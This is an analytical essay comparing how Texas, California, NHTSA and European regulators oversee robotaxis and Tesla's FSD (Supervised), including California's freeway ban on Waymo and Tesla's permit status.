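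Texas DMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), an information sheet for police, gives a slightly lower threshold than the act: driving that "could" cause such an injury, rather than driving "likely" to cause one. A company fighting a suspension would presumably hold the department to the act's wording.

A company might also argue that a robotaxi with working brakes that makes poor driving decisions is still in "safe operational condition". I doubt this would work, because the act gives adjustments to the automated driving system as an example of how a company might correct a problem.

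If the threshold is met, TxDMV sends the company a notice of intent with its evidence, a deadline for correcting the problem, and the penalty if the company doesn't. The penalty can be a restriction, or the suspension, revocation or cancellation of the authorization. The act says only that the deadline must be "reasonable". Suppose TxDMV allows 14 days, the company fails to correct the problem, and everyone then uses all the time the act gives them:

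| Step | Time allowed | Day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TxDMV sends the notice | | 0 |
| The deadline passes and TxDMV issues its decision | "Reasonable" (14 days here) | 14 |
| The company asks TxDMV to review the decision | 10 days | 24 |
| TxDMV upholds it, and the suspension takes effect | 10 days | 34 |
| The company asks for a hearing | 10 days | 44 |
| TxDMV passes the request to the state's hearings office | 10 days | 54 |
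| Last day for the hearing | 60 days after the suspension takes effect | 94 |

The company can keep carrying passengers until day 34. TxDMV could shorten this by answering the company's request for review the day it arrives, but the company can wait until day 24 to make that request. If the company never requests a review, the decision becomes final on day 25.

If the hearings office hasn't held the hearing by day 94, the company automatically gets its authorization back, even if it has corrected nothing and the delay was the state's fault. This stops officials from closing a business indefinitely by never scheduling its hearing. But a backlog at the hearings office could also put a dangerous car back on the road.

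TxDMV can suspend an authorization immediately only for paperwork failures. A company must update its application documents within 30 days of a material change and supply current ones when the department asks. After a bad crash, TxDMV could demand a new statement that the cars can obey traffic law, and the company could keep its authorization by signing one.

By early December 2026, no suspension or restriction by TxDMV seems to have become public. This is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because the system was only six months old and the act doesn't require TxDMV to publish its notices. A company could receive a notice and correct the problem without the public hearing of it.

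### California: regular reports and immediate restrictions

The California DMV receives information from companies whether or not anyone complains. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the part of the April 2026 rules that covers cars in service, requires these reports from a company like Waymo:

| Report | When it is due |
| --- | --- |
| Crashes, with the full text of the federal crash report | On the federal deadlines |
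| Autonomous miles, for each car | Every quarter |
| Cars that became immobilised | Every quarter |
| System failures | Every quarter |
| Safety defects reported to NHTSA | The same day |
| Police notices of noncompliance | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for priority |

After a crash, the department can also demand video and sensor data from the 30 seconds before impact. A company with nothing to report for a quarter has to say so.

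Mileage is the most useful figure for judging safety, and California already collected it for test cars. The California Assembly Transportation Committee could therefore report that companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025, 4.192 million of them driverless.

Since 1 July 2026, California police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The rule that creates the notice sets no fine, although the California DMV describes it as letting police cite companies for moving violations. The notice is useful because the department learns of the violation and can consider it when deciding about the company's permit. In Texas, the company gets a traffic ticket, but SB 2807 doesn't require anyone to send it to TxDMV.

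The California DMV can also demand information about a particular incident. One ground for doing so is a credible report on a "publicly accessible" platform, so a passer-by's video can be enough to start an inquiry. If the company doesn't answer, the DMV can suspend its permit.

In 2024, California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* let the department take away a permit, normally after 30 days' notice. Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit under the older rules. The 2026 rules also let the department cut the number of cars or their hours, keep them off certain kinds of road or out of certain weather, or put a person back in the car. Officials may be more willing to act when they don't have to shut down a whole service to deal with one fault.

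Most suspensions still need 30 days' notice. But the department can restrict or suspend a permit at once if it determines that the cars pose an "imminent hazard", if the company has misrepresented safety information, or if the cars are under an open federal recall for their driving system. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime, and a suspended company has to show why the suspension should end.

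Local emergency officials can act faster, but their power is narrower. They can close an area to robotaxis during an emergency such as a fire, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

### Waymo's removal from California freeways

In November 2026 the California DMV used its immediate powers against Waymo, the company with by far the longest driverless record in the state. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In a separate incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a driver filmed a Waymo car apparently trying to pass Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

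The department barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, six days after the Route 101 incident. The order covers both driverless testing and the commercial service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo's cars could still drive on ordinary streets.

The department had tried milder measures first. It told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo had also already tried to fix the fault. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* links to a TechCrunch report that the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June to stop them driving into highway construction zones.

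The department can cite an "imminent hazard" either to restrict a permit immediately or to suspend it. It almost certainly used the power to restrict, since Waymo kept its permits and lost access only to freeways. The order has no end date, but Waymo can regain freeway access by giving the department data that show it has corrected the problem.

Waymo responded that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only other markets where it had been using them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The order covers only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's decision therefore gave people working on Austin's freeways some protection, though Waymo might have paused anyway.

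If the same three cars had driven into roadworks in Austin, TxDMV would have had to decide whether serious injury was "likely". It could have made a decent case that it was, because a car at freeway speed can easily kill a construction worker. TxDMV would then have had to give Waymo a reasonable time to correct the fault. Even with a one-day deadline and an instant review, Waymo could have kept its cars on the freeway for about 11 days after the notice, and longer if TxDMV took its full time. California's order took effect on the day it was issued.

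If officials act quickly and are wrong, a company can lose part of its business before anyone hears its side, and its passengers may switch to human drivers who are more dangerous. Texas protects companies better against that mistake. I think California has the better rule for a recurring fault around pedestrians, because a few weeks of lost freeway trips matter much less than a death. The argument is weaker for a fault that mostly causes delays.

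California was not especially open about its order, however. The order took effect on 11 November, but the department did not announce it until the 17th, so passengers and road crews went almost a week without an official explanation.

### What NHTSA collects and can do

Most of what the public knows about Tesla's robotaxi crashes comes from a federal crash-reporting order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021 and revised in June 2025. It requires companies to report certain crashes that happen while a driving system is engaged or shortly after someone switches it off. For a Level 2 system, companies must report the more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag. For an automated driving system, they must also report crashes that do only modest damage.

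Covington notes that California's reporting duties overlap with NHTSA's order. If NHTSA withdrew the order, California's rules would keep the June 2025 requirements in force within the state. Texas's SB 2807 has no similar requirements, so the public could then lose its main source of information on Tesla's crashes in Austin.

Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold parts of their reports as confidential business information. In 2025 Tesla withheld the written accounts of its Austin crashes, while Waymo let NHTSA publish its own. Readers could see that a Tesla had hit something but often couldn't tell whether the Tesla or another driver had caused the crash. Tesla seems to have disclosed more since, because by November 2026 Motorhead could count the crashes in which remote operators had intervened. Complaints about secrecy also extend to the cars Tesla sells. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot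 and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) tries to identify deaths that the public records obscure.

Since opening its audit of the Cybercab in September, NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain its certification of the car, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026). NHTSA cited "public information" as its reason for opening the audit and mentioned no crash or injury.

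An audit does not take cars off the road. Before NHTSA opened this one, Tesla had told the agency that it planned to add more Cybercabs and locations, and it did both that autumn. If NHTSA finds that the Cybercab breaks a standard, it can order a recall. Such a finding could also cause problems for Tesla in Texas, where the company has stated that the car's driving system complies with federal law.

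### Tesla's crash record in Austin

Tesla reported nine crashes in Austin over six months of 2025, according to Bloomberg News' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026). Cybercabs had eight crashes in about their first two months, according to Loynds' *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026). The table lists these with the counts from earlier sections. Its first three rows overlap, so they can't be added together.

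| Period | Crashes | Miles in the period | Monitor aboard | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six months of 2025 | 9 | Not given | Yes | Bloomberg News |
| First eight months of service | 14 | Not given | Probably in all | Bloomberg |
| July 2025 to April 2026 | 17 | Not given | Yes, in all 17 | The Next Web |
| January to July 2026, unmonitored cars only | "Zero notable incidents" | 380,000 | No | Tesla, via Fox Business |
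| About two months from 3 September 2026, Cybercabs only | 8 | Not given | Presumably not | Loynds |

Only Tesla's own claim includes a mileage figure. Federal records partly support the claim, since they list no crash of a car without a supervisor up to April. After that, the claim depends on what Tesla means by "notable", and a minor collision that NHTSA requires Tesla to report might not count as notable.

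Even if Tesla's unmonitored cars had no crashes, 380,000 miles would be too few to show much about their safety. Human drivers have one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. At that rate, a driver would average 0.76 crashes over 380,000 miles and have a 47% chance of none. A car that crashed twice as often would still have a 22% chance of none.

We know of eight Cybercab crashes, but we can't calculate a crash rate because Tesla hasn't published the Cybercab's mileage. Tesla's announcements suggest that its unmonitored cars of both models drove about 2.1 million miles between 3 September and 18 October. If Cybercabs drove half of those miles, they crashed once per 130,000 miles. If they drove a tenth, they crashed once per 26,000 miles. Both rates assume that all eight crashes happened in those weeks, which may not be true.

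### Why the rates are hard to compare

The Cybercab's figure of one crash per 130,000 miles and the human figure of one per 500,000 count different kinds of crashes, so they don't show that the Cybercab is about four times as dangerous. The human figure counts crashes that were reported to the police. Tesla has to report minor bumps that two human drivers might settle between themselves, and it has to report a crash even if another driver ran into a stationary Cybercab. A fair comparison would count only crashes of similar severity for both, such as those that set off an airbag.

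The same problem distorts a comparison of Tesla's two services. Tesla had three reportable crashes in the Bay Area by October 2025, fewer than in Austin, but it doesn't have to report minor crashes for Level 2 cars like those in the Bay Area. If both services had the same crashes, the federal records would still show more in Austin.

The monitors also make it hard to tell from Tesla's crash record whether the software is improving. A monitor prevents some crashes, and those never appear in the crash data. When Tesla removes the monitor, crashes per mile could rise even if the software has improved. To measure the software itself, we would need to know how often monitors intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't, and Tesla has published neither.

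A fleet's crash rate also depends on where it drives. The newsletter Motorhead argues that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have recently grown faster than its miles. The software may have got worse, but Tesla was also adding cities and a new model, and there are so few crashes that a handful more can change the trend. Motorhead also notes that among owners using FSD (Supervised), the share of miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. City streets have more junctions, cyclists and parked cars, so a shift like this can raise a fleet's crash rate even if it drives as well as before.

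Even one company's safety results can differ from city to city. Waymo's cars crash 68% less often than human drivers overall, but Austin is an exception, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reports that robotaxis have their largest safety advantage over human drivers in Phoenix.

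### Do either state's rules make the service safer?

Waymo's weaker results in Austin do not make a strong case for California's approach. Arizona, like Texas, lets companies certify their own driverless cars, but Waymo has not done badly in Phoenix. The roads, the weather and the length of time Waymo has spent in each city explain the Austin results at least as plausibly as light regulation does.

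Waymo isn't a clean test of Texas's rules because it passed California's reviews before it offered driverless rides in Austin, so Texans may be benefiting from California's process. A company that had developed its cars under Texas law alone would be a better test. Tesla comes closest, but it has no driverless service in California to compare with the one in Austin.

Researchers might eventually learn whether Texas's rules improve safety by comparing crashes per mile before and after May 2026, when TxDMV's authorization became compulsory. They would need mileage from every company and a way to separate the effect of the law from that of new software and the Cybercab, which arrived within months of it. For now, there is no good evidence that either state's rules have produced a safer service.

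There is better evidence that California can find and stop a particular danger sooner. It is harder to say whether the freeway order prevented any injuries. To estimate its effect on injuries, we would need to know how often Waymo's cars entered construction zones per freeway mile, how often human drivers do the same, and how Waymo's former freeway passengers now travel.

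## European approval of FSD (Supervised)

In Europe, Tesla has been seeking approval for customers to use FSD (Supervised), the Level 2 product that its Bay Area drivers use, in their own cars. Even if every EU government agreed, the approval would not allow Tesla to run driverless taxis.

European officials do, however, examine a Level 2 system before customers may use it, which no American regulator does. Tesla agreed in October 2026 to rename the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, though most of the official documents use the older name.

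### Type approval

Type approval is official confirmation, before sale, that a vehicle or system meets the rules. Manufacturers apply for it to one of the EU's national vehicle authorities, and Tesla chose the Dutch one, the RDW. In its statement on its Tesla decision, the RDW says it issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for whole vehicles and components. A driver-assistance system counts as a component.

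The United States relies on self-certification instead, so Tesla could release FSD to owners there whenever it thought the software was ready.

### Regulation 171 and Article 39

UN Regulation 171 sets rules for "driver control assistance systems", which steer and control speed while a driver supervises. FSD does not fully comply with it, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. Tesla therefore also needed an exemption under Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which covers new technology that existing rules do not allow for.

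To get the exemption, the applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as the current requirements would make it, according to Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency. Tesla didn't have to prove that FSD drives better than a person. Traficom's account of the law in June 2026 gives roughly this division:

| Function | Route |
| --- | --- |
| Steering and speed control with the driver's hands on the wheel | Existing rules |
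| Hands off the wheel on motorways | Existing rules |
| Hands off the wheel on other roads | Exemption |
| Adapting to the speed of traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate | Exemption |
| Requirements written for separate functions, which do not fit FSD's design | Individual exemptions |

The last row concerns how Tesla built the software. An inspector can test lane keeping and speed control one at a time if they are separate functions, but FSD is an "end-to-end" system that does everything as a single unit.

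Before Tesla, Ford used Article 39 to get an exemption for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Tesla asked for considerably more, because its request covered city streets and country roads, which have junctions, cyclists and oncoming traffic.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, wrote to the RDW on 16 April 2026 to object. Its *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) argued that the system appeared to go beyond even the next set of amendments to Regulation 171. ETSC has long been concerned about hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the car starts by itself, such as a lane change the driver didn't ask for.

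### Tesla's application to the RDW

Tesla and the RDW began a joint testing programme in about September 2024. In an email that InsideEVs quotes, Tesla says it produced thousands of pages of documentation, ran thousands of test-track scenarios and demonstrated the system to regulators from almost every EU country.

Tesla and the RDW disagreed publicly about when the review would end. On 22 November 2025, Tesla wrote on X that the RDW had committed to granting Dutch approval in February 2026. The RDW replied that under their agreed schedule, Tesla was expected to *demonstrate* in February that the system met the standards, and that it was too early to know whether Tesla would do so. heise online's *Tesla FSD in the EU* noted that the RDW had not yet said whether it could approve the system.

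In January Musk still hoped for approval "next month", but February passed without a decision and Tesla then named another date. EVXL's *RDW Confirms Tesla FSD (Supervised) Is in Its Final Review Stage* (2026) reported on 20 March that the RDW had confirmed the assessment was in its final steps but had given no date of its own.

The RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026, about six weeks after the end of February. EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026) reports that the approval came on the expected date this time.

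The approval lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but they must keep watching the road. Sensors check that the driver is watching and has both hands free to take over. The car warns drivers who seem inattentive, and those who keep ignoring the road temporarily lose access to the system. The approval was provisional, applied only in the Netherlands and covered only Teslas with the latest hardware. The RDW also required Tesla to report on the system every month, rather than once a year as EU law normally requires.

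### What the RDW tested

In its June *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW said it had carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million km that test vehicles had driven in Europe with FSD.

That is about 1.1 million miles, or 22 times the distance California requires before driverless testing, and is enough to expose common failures. The data reflect the driver and the software together, which is the right measure for a Level 2 system.

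The RDW compared the test vehicles with recent Teslas that did not have FSD. This was sensible, because comparing them with all cars on the road would have credited FSD with the benefits of the Teslas' newer brakes and other safety equipment. The drivers are a weaker part of the comparison. If Tesla employees drove the test vehicles, as they did in Finland, they were probably more alert than a customer who has used FSD every day for a year and come to trust it.

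ETSC cites a Reuters report of 15 June that Tesla had presented misleading safety data to European regulators. After a parliamentary discussion the next day, the RDW said that the data it used came from Europe, that it had checked how Tesla collected them, and that its own experts had reviewed Tesla's statistics. This account answers the charge that the agency simply accepted Tesla's claims, but outsiders can't check it because the RDW treats much of what manufacturers submit as commercially confidential.

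The RDW became more cautious about its conclusion. It described FSD as "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April, but as "at least as safe" in June. The June wording is closer to what Article 39 requires and much easier to defend.

By then, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million km "without any relevant incidents". The RDW doesn't define "relevant" or say whether FSD was on for the whole distance. At the American rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, ordinary drivers would have had about 30 crashes over that distance. The RDW is probably leaving out minor crashes and those that other drivers caused, though the Dutch record could be extraordinarily good. The record is also weak evidence about deaths, since at the American rate one would expect only about 0.2 over that distance.

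### How a Dutch approval can spread

Any other EU country may recognise the Dutch approval for its own roads without repeating the tests. The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD* reports that Slovenia did this.

The other way is to get approval for the whole EU at once. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator RDW notifies EU of plan to approve Tesla FSD (Supervised)* that the RDW notified the European Commission in April that it would seek this approval. National officials then vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

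The EU committee has yet to vote on FSD (Supervised). It heard the Dutch case on 5 May, when Nordic officials asked about speeding, winter safety and the name "Full Self-Driving", according to evmagazine.eu's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*. The committee was to discuss the system again on 30 June, and officials at the time expected a vote in October. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next meeting was moved from 1 December to 7 December, then to 15 December. The draft agenda lists the request "with possible vote", so the committee could still postpone a decision.

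Accounts differ on what happens if Tesla loses the EU vote. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that a rejection would invalidate the national approvals, and Jakobi adds that they would expire after six months. In November 2025, the RDW wrote that without a majority the exemption would stay valid in the Netherlands, and other countries could still adopt it. Perhaps the RDW meant a vote that falls short of a majority, while the other two sources meant a formal refusal.

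If Tesla wins European approval, the Commission will have to start adapting the permanent rules, probably by amending Regulation 171. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any company could use the technology.

In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, ETSC objects that the vote is effectively a major decision about the future of assisted driving, but the committee will take it behind closed doors with no formal role for outside groups. electrive's *EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain* (2026) quotes ETSC's complaint that the committee could allow hands-free driving across Europe "on the back of a single national approval". The complaint has some force, because a country that recognises the approval without testing the system contributes no new evidence when it votes.

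### Where each country stands

No other country followed the Dutch decision for nearly a month, according to evmagazine.eu's *Tesla FSD Supervised in Europe*. ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* dates the first recognitions to May. Belgium and Denmark had also recognised the Dutch approval by 12 June, so they did not receive the letter in ETSC's *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), which urged transport ministers to ask for more evidence. The Czech Republic had also approved the system by early October, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026).

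In November, Italy became the twelfth European country to approve FSD (Supervised), counting the Netherlands, according to *Tesla TAD* (Schock, 2026), which relied on Tesla's announcement. *Tesla's assisted driving system gets the green light for rollout in Italy* (Chen, 2026) also reported the approval.

These are the main positions known by 5 December 2026:

| Country | Position | Reported by |
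| --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | Approved the system on 10 April and requested EU approval | RDW |
| Lithuania, Estonia | Recognised the approval by late May | ETSC |
| Belgium, Denmark | Recognised it by 12 June | ETSC |
| Slovenia | Recognised it in September | The Next Web |
| Czech Republic | Approved by early October | The News International |
| Latvia | Approved in October | Schock |
| Finland | Agreed before Italy did, after raising detailed concerns | Schock |
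| Italy | Approved in November | Schock, Chen |
| Greece | Announced a bill in May to recognise the approval | ETSC |
| Germany | Has not recognised it, but supports EU approval | Jakobi, Stan |
| France | Will vote yes on 15 December | Claims Journal |
| Sweden | Plans to vote no while the system can exceed speed limits | Schock |

Faisal puts the twelve countries' share of the EU population at about 28.7%. Germany has nearly 19% and France about 15%. If the twelve, Germany and France all vote yes, Tesla will have 14 countries and roughly 62% of the population, just short of both thresholds. Adding Spain or Poland would meet both. Adding Malta would meet only the country threshold, because its population is so small.

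### Speed, steering and other objections

Speed has caused the most trouble. Under the April approval, a driver could set FSD to go up to 50% above the speed limit it detected, or 120 km/h on an 80 km/h road. Traficom notes that the car would not drive at that speed continuously, because it also adapts to conditions, and that it could not exceed 120 km/h on Finnish motorways.

Tesla wanted the margin because the system sometimes misreads the speed limit and because a car that obeys the limit strictly can disrupt traffic that doesn't. Misreading is a real problem. If the car reads 50 on a road where the limit is 80, a 50% margin lets it reach 75, whereas a 10% margin holds it to 55 until the driver intervenes. But the same setting also lets a driver speed deliberately, which Traficom thought would be common because speeding already is.

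Traficom also worried about how quickly a driver could take over. A driver using FSD must first reach for the wheel, which may be turning, while still watching the road, whereas a driver already holding the wheel can correct the car at once. The delay could matter a great deal on ice at 100 km/h. Some Teslas have an unusually shaped steering wheel that is harder to grip.

The agency also asked about overtaking on winding, hilly roads, where the cameras may not see far enough ahead. It asked how the approval accounted for wear, since Tesla's maintenance programme doesn't include regular inspections of the car.

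Traficom described its overall view of FSD as positive and thought the system often made safer decisions than a human driver. Its doubt was about the driver, whose supervision is the system's main protection against mistakes.

France complained about speed and driver monitoring and at first said it would oppose the system in its existing form. It announced its own tests in September and, after Tesla made changes, its support on 4 December. The French transport ministry has also asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads.

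### The European and American versions

Many of the regulators' objections led to changes in the product. On 3 November the RDW announced that it had approved the new speed limit (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The RDW also approved the new name, which must appear on the car's display and in the manual.

| | Europe, April 2026 | Europe, after the autumn changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
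| Name | FSD Supervised | Tesla Assisted Driving |
| Highest margin over the detected speed limit | 50% | 10%, returning to zero each time the car starts |
| Hands | Could be off the wheel | Must be on the wheel above 130 km/h |
| Warnings to an inattentive driver | As first approved | Earlier |

The rule about hands will matter mostly in Germany, where parts of the motorway have no speed limit. More changes may follow, since Jakobi reports that the Commission and the other parties still thought some were needed before an EU-wide release.

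These limits don't apply to Tesla in the United States, where it chooses the settings itself and can release a new version without prior approval. The Next Web (2026) reports that the RDW approved version 2026.3.6 one day after Musk promised that a future version 15 would "far exceed human levels of safety". Tesla can't send a substantially different system to European cars just because it thinks the new one is better.

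The RDW says the European and American versions differ in software and functions and are "NOT comparable". This weakens any argument for European approval that relies on Tesla's American safety figures. It also weakens ETSC's argument based on the American investigations into FSD, though a fault in one version is still a good reason to check the other for it.

### Tesla's complaints and the replies

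In a November 2025 post, Tesla complained that it had to gather evidence for exemptions one rule at a time, and that its existing fleet's safety record was not enough by itself. Tesla asked owners to contact the RDW to thank it and show their excitement.

The RDW thanked the people who had already written and asked others not to. It explained that the messages were taking up its customer service staff's time and would have "no impact whatsoever" on the schedule. It said it would approve the system only when Tesla had "convincingly demonstrated" that it was safe.

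Tesla reasonably argues that the rules don't fully fit a system built as a single unit, and Traficom agrees. Tesla therefore seeks exemptions from requirements that assume a different design. But an authority can't judge whether an exemption preserves safety without knowing which protection it removes. Tesla's fleet record can't show this, because most of that record comes from different software on different roads.

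Tesla also privately pressed the RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000, according to emails obtained by Reuters and described in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026). Companies often ask regulators for lighter reviews and lower fees, and these requests don't prove that Tesla got a weaker review. But they make the RDW's confidentiality harder to accept, because outsiders have to trust that the agency resisted.

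Politicians have been more receptive than the RDW's customer service. Schock reports that Italy's transport minister, Matteo Salvini, urged quick European approval after a phone call with Musk in late October, and Italy approved the system a few weeks later. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister backed rapid approval in October as Tesla offered to change the name.

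The delay since April is partly due to the time other countries took to raise objections and Tesla took to respond. Tesla agreed to accept a 10% speed margin, which suggests that it could have offered one earlier and might have won over France and Germany sooner. In October, Musk forecast EU approval in the first quarter of 2027, according to Schock. On 3 December, Musk told shareholders to expect it that month.

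## Is regulation what keeps Tesla from driverless service in California?

Musk has pointed to California's regulators as an obstacle since at least October 2024. On an earnings call that month, he said the state had "quite a long regulatory approval process". He said he would be "shocked" if Tesla didn't get approval the next year, though the company didn't fully control this. According to Reuters, he kept saying for more than a year that Tesla was months away from a driverless service in California, pending regulators' approval.

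Musk has not set this out as a formal argument, but it needs three premises:

- Tesla's system is ready to carry Californians without a driver.
- Tesla has asked the state for permission.
- The state has held that permission up.

Tesla did apply for one permit soon after the call, the CPUC charter permit that its Bay Area service now uses. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that a company needs this permit before it can join the CPUC's programmes for automated vehicles, so Musk could fairly have called it a first step. The CPUC granted it in about four months, which is not a long delay, and Tesla did not then apply to any of those programmes.

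### What the test records show

California DMV records that Reuters reported on 26 February 2026 show that Tesla logged no autonomous test miles on the state's roads in 2025, for the sixth year in a row. It had logged 562 miles in total since 2016. A department spokesperson said that Tesla held only the entry-level permit, which covers testing with a driver, and had not applied for any other.

Other companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the same reporting year, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

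Until at least February 2026, Tesla had not asked for permission to run driverless cars in California, so the state could not have been delaying its approval. Tesla already had the permit it needed to begin testing.

Tesla also passed up easier rules. It could have applied for driverless testing at any time in 2025, before California set a minimum mileage, though it would have had to test the cars first. The first draft of the new rules came out in April 2025, and if Tesla expected to need 50,000 test miles, it had a good reason to start driving them rather than wait for the state to finish.

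Movemnt's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024* explains that companies have to report only their tests on California's public roads, and can leave out private tracks, other states, simulation and any system below Level 3. Tesla may have done a great deal of private testing, and it was certainly driving in Austin. It also had its Bay Area drivers and its customers using FSD (Supervised) every day, and may have thought it could learn more from them than from a small test fleet. The zero therefore means that Tesla reported none of the one kind of driving that California counts towards a driverless permit, but it doesn't measure how good the software is.

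The figures also stop at the end of November 2025. The California DMV published them the following February, so the 2026 totals will probably not appear until early 2027. Tesla could have driven 50,000 test miles this year without the public knowing yet.

### Tesla's permits in December 2026

Tesla had the same level of permission in California in October 2026 as it had 19 months earlier. *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (California DMV, 2025) lists "Tesla" among the companies permitted to test with a driver in March 2025. On 23 October 2026, the company, now listed as "Tesla Robotaxi LLC", was one of 26 that held this permit (California DMV, 2026).

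The department updated its lists of driverless testing and deployment permits on 5 November. Tesla was on neither. These are the companies that were, with Tesla added for comparison:

| Company | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zoox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuro | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mercedes-Benz | Yes | No | Yes, for a Level 3 system |
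| WeRide | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tensor Auto | Yes | Yes | No |
| AutoMo USA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tesla | Yes | No | No |

The only December statement about Tesla's CPUC permits is in the machine-written Sina Finance article, which says that Tesla is on none of the agency's four lists of automated-vehicle permit holders. I wouldn't rely on that article alone, but the California DMV's lists confirm most of it. Tesla has no driverless testing or deployment permit from the DMV, so the only CPUC programme it could have joined is the pilot for free rides in test cars with a driver.

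Tesla could in theory have received a driverless testing permit between 5 November and early December, but it would probably have announced the permit, since investors have awaited one for two years.

A pending application is harder to rule out, because the department's lists show only permits it has issued, and the spokesperson's statement that Tesla had applied for nothing more is nine months old. If Tesla has applied since then, regulators may be delaying the company today. That still wouldn't support what Musk was saying in 2024 and 2025.

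### Whether the system was ready

Tesla's behaviour in Austin is a useful test of readiness because Texas did not require a permit for driverless operation when the service began. Tesla could legally have run cars without a human monitor from the first day, but for seven months it kept one in every car that carried passengers.

The reason Musk gave was safety, not regulation. On an earnings call in October 2025, four months after the Austin service began, he called Tesla "paranoid about safety" and described its entry into new markets as cautious. He said Tesla could probably "just let it loose" but preferred not to take the risk.

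California's rules were not what kept drivers in Tesla's cars in 2025. If California had copied Texas's law that year, Tesla would most likely have kept its Bay Area drivers anyway, as it kept its Austin monitors. By Musk's account, the system was ready in October 2025 and Tesla was simply being careful. I doubt the distinction matters much, because a company that thinks its cars could probably manage alone, but keeps a person in each one in case they can't, has not yet decided that they are ready. This was still a sensible way to launch a robotaxi service.

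The argument gets weaker from January 2026, when Tesla began removing the monitors, and much weaker from August, when the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without them. By November the Bay Area seems to have been the only place where drivers still supervised Tesla's robotaxis. If California switched to Texas's rules now, I expect Tesla would remove the drivers from some Bay Area cars within months. So the permit requirement is probably part of why the drivers are still there, even though Tesla is not known to have tried to meet it.

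That expectation could be wrong, because a system can be ready for one city but not another. San Francisco has steep hills, thick fog, trams and narrow streets full of double-parked vans. Even Waymo's safety results vary from city to city. Tesla has not published how often its Bay Area drivers have to take over, which would be the most useful evidence.

### The case that the rules put Tesla off

Tesla has a better argument than Musk's, and it doesn't depend on Tesla having applied. California's rules might keep Tesla out by making an application more burdensome than it is worth. Similarly, if a city charged a million dollars for a café licence, few people would apply, even if many wanted to open a café.

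Tesla criticised several of those requirements in written comments on the draft rules in 2025. According to Reuters, it questioned the minimum mileage and the need for testing on California roads, and complained of "overly burdensome reporting requirements" for crashes and other system failures.

The objection to requiring in-state testing seems to me the strongest. Tesla said in July 2026 that its cars had driven 380,000 miles without supervision, more than seven times what California requires before driverless testing, but none of those miles count. Much of what a car learns to handle in Austin, such as a cyclist swerving or a van reversing out of a drive, happens in San José too. California already lets makers of heavy trucks drive 80% of their required miles in other states. If the same share applied to cars, Tesla would need only 10,000 miles in California before it could apply to test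 without a driver.

California does have a reason to be wary of miles driven in Texas. Texas doesn't require companies to report system failures, so a figure of 380,000 miles from there could come with no record of what went wrong. California could credit miles from other states if the company submits the same failure reports for them that it would for miles driven in California. This would address Tesla's objection to repeating the driving, though Tesla also objects to the reporting.

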